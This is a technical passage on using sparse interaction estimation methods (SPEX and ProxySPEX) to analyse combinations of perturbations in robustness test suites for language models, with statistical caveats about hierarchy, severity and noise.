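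Sparsity was weakest for short inputs, which is where a perturbation suite would need it. In reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients, 37% of all those possible. In reviews of more than 1,000 words, it found only about 82. Short inputs have fewer possible combinations, so a moderate number of interactions makes up a large share of them.

### ProxySPEX and hierarchical interactions

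Tens of thousands of calls to a large model take a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number to about a tenth by also assuming that large interactions come with large effects for their subsets. If three words interact strongly, for example, pairs of those words should too. To check this, they took the largest coefficients from 20 samples of two tasks, removed one member at a time from each interaction, and counted how often the smaller set was also among the largest. On average, it was more than 80% of the time.

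ProxySPEX runs randomly chosen configurations and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It then calculates the trees' Walsh-Hadamard coefficients exactly, without further model calls, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy on reviews and image captions. Boosted trees clearly outperformed random forests in these comparisons, which suggests an easy experiment of replacing TestifAI's random forest with boosted trees.

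The method did much worse on an invented function with ten interactions of five inputs each and no effects involving fewer inputs. Trees split on one input at a time, and in this function no single input improves the predictions until the tree has split on the other four in its interaction.

One of Butler and colleagues' studies resembles a robustness suite because it measures accuracy on a set of questions. They switched off attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of the text, in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Those layers have 96 heads, which gives about 10²⁹ combinations. They tested 5,000 random combinations on 120 history questions, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They then used the model fitted to the results to choose which heads to keep.

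On the 111 held-out questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen by a LASSO without interactions or as the best of 5,000 random selections. The estimated interactions were therefore useful for choosing a good subset, although the study didn't test individual interactions separately. Accuracy on 120 questions can have a standard error of more than 4 points, so the method evidently tolerates noisy scores when there are thousands of them.

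### From removed words to added perturbations

Neither paper tests robustness perturbations. Their mathematics applies to any set of on/off switches, but a tester can expect similar savings only if several conditions hold.

Each perturbation needs one fixed "on" version, and every combination must leave a valid task with the same correct answer. Random configurations switch on about half of the perturbations, so floor effects are as great a risk as in a fractional factorial design.

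A sparse model also fits less well when the perturbations are more severe. Suppose each of ten perturbations multiplies the success rate by the same factor, regardless of which others are present. If that factor is 0.9, the ten main effects explain 98.8% of the variation between configurations. If it is 0.5, they explain about 59%, and adding all 45 pairwise interactions raises this to 89%. Every coefficient is non-zero even though the perturbations don't interact on the multiplicative scale. A tester can instead fit the logarithm of the success rate, which makes the effects additive, provided that no configuration has a success rate of zero.

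ProxySPEX also depends on the hierarchy holding. Like heredity in a factorial design, the hierarchy can hold for a pair that is harmful only in combination, but it fails when one perturbation reverses another's effect. The evidence for hierarchy comes from words and image patches within single inputs. Different questions in a suite may have different interactions, and averaging combines them, so the suite's average score can have more non-zero coefficients than the score on any one question.

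The last condition is enough data to separate small coefficients from chance. With 10,000 independent answers spread over balanced configurations and accuracy near 80%, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.4 points. Among the 469 effects and interactions of up to three of 14 perturbations, about 21 would exceed two standard errors by chance. A tester should therefore hold back some random configurations to check the predictions, as both papers do, and then run the few configurations that measure each suspected interaction directly.
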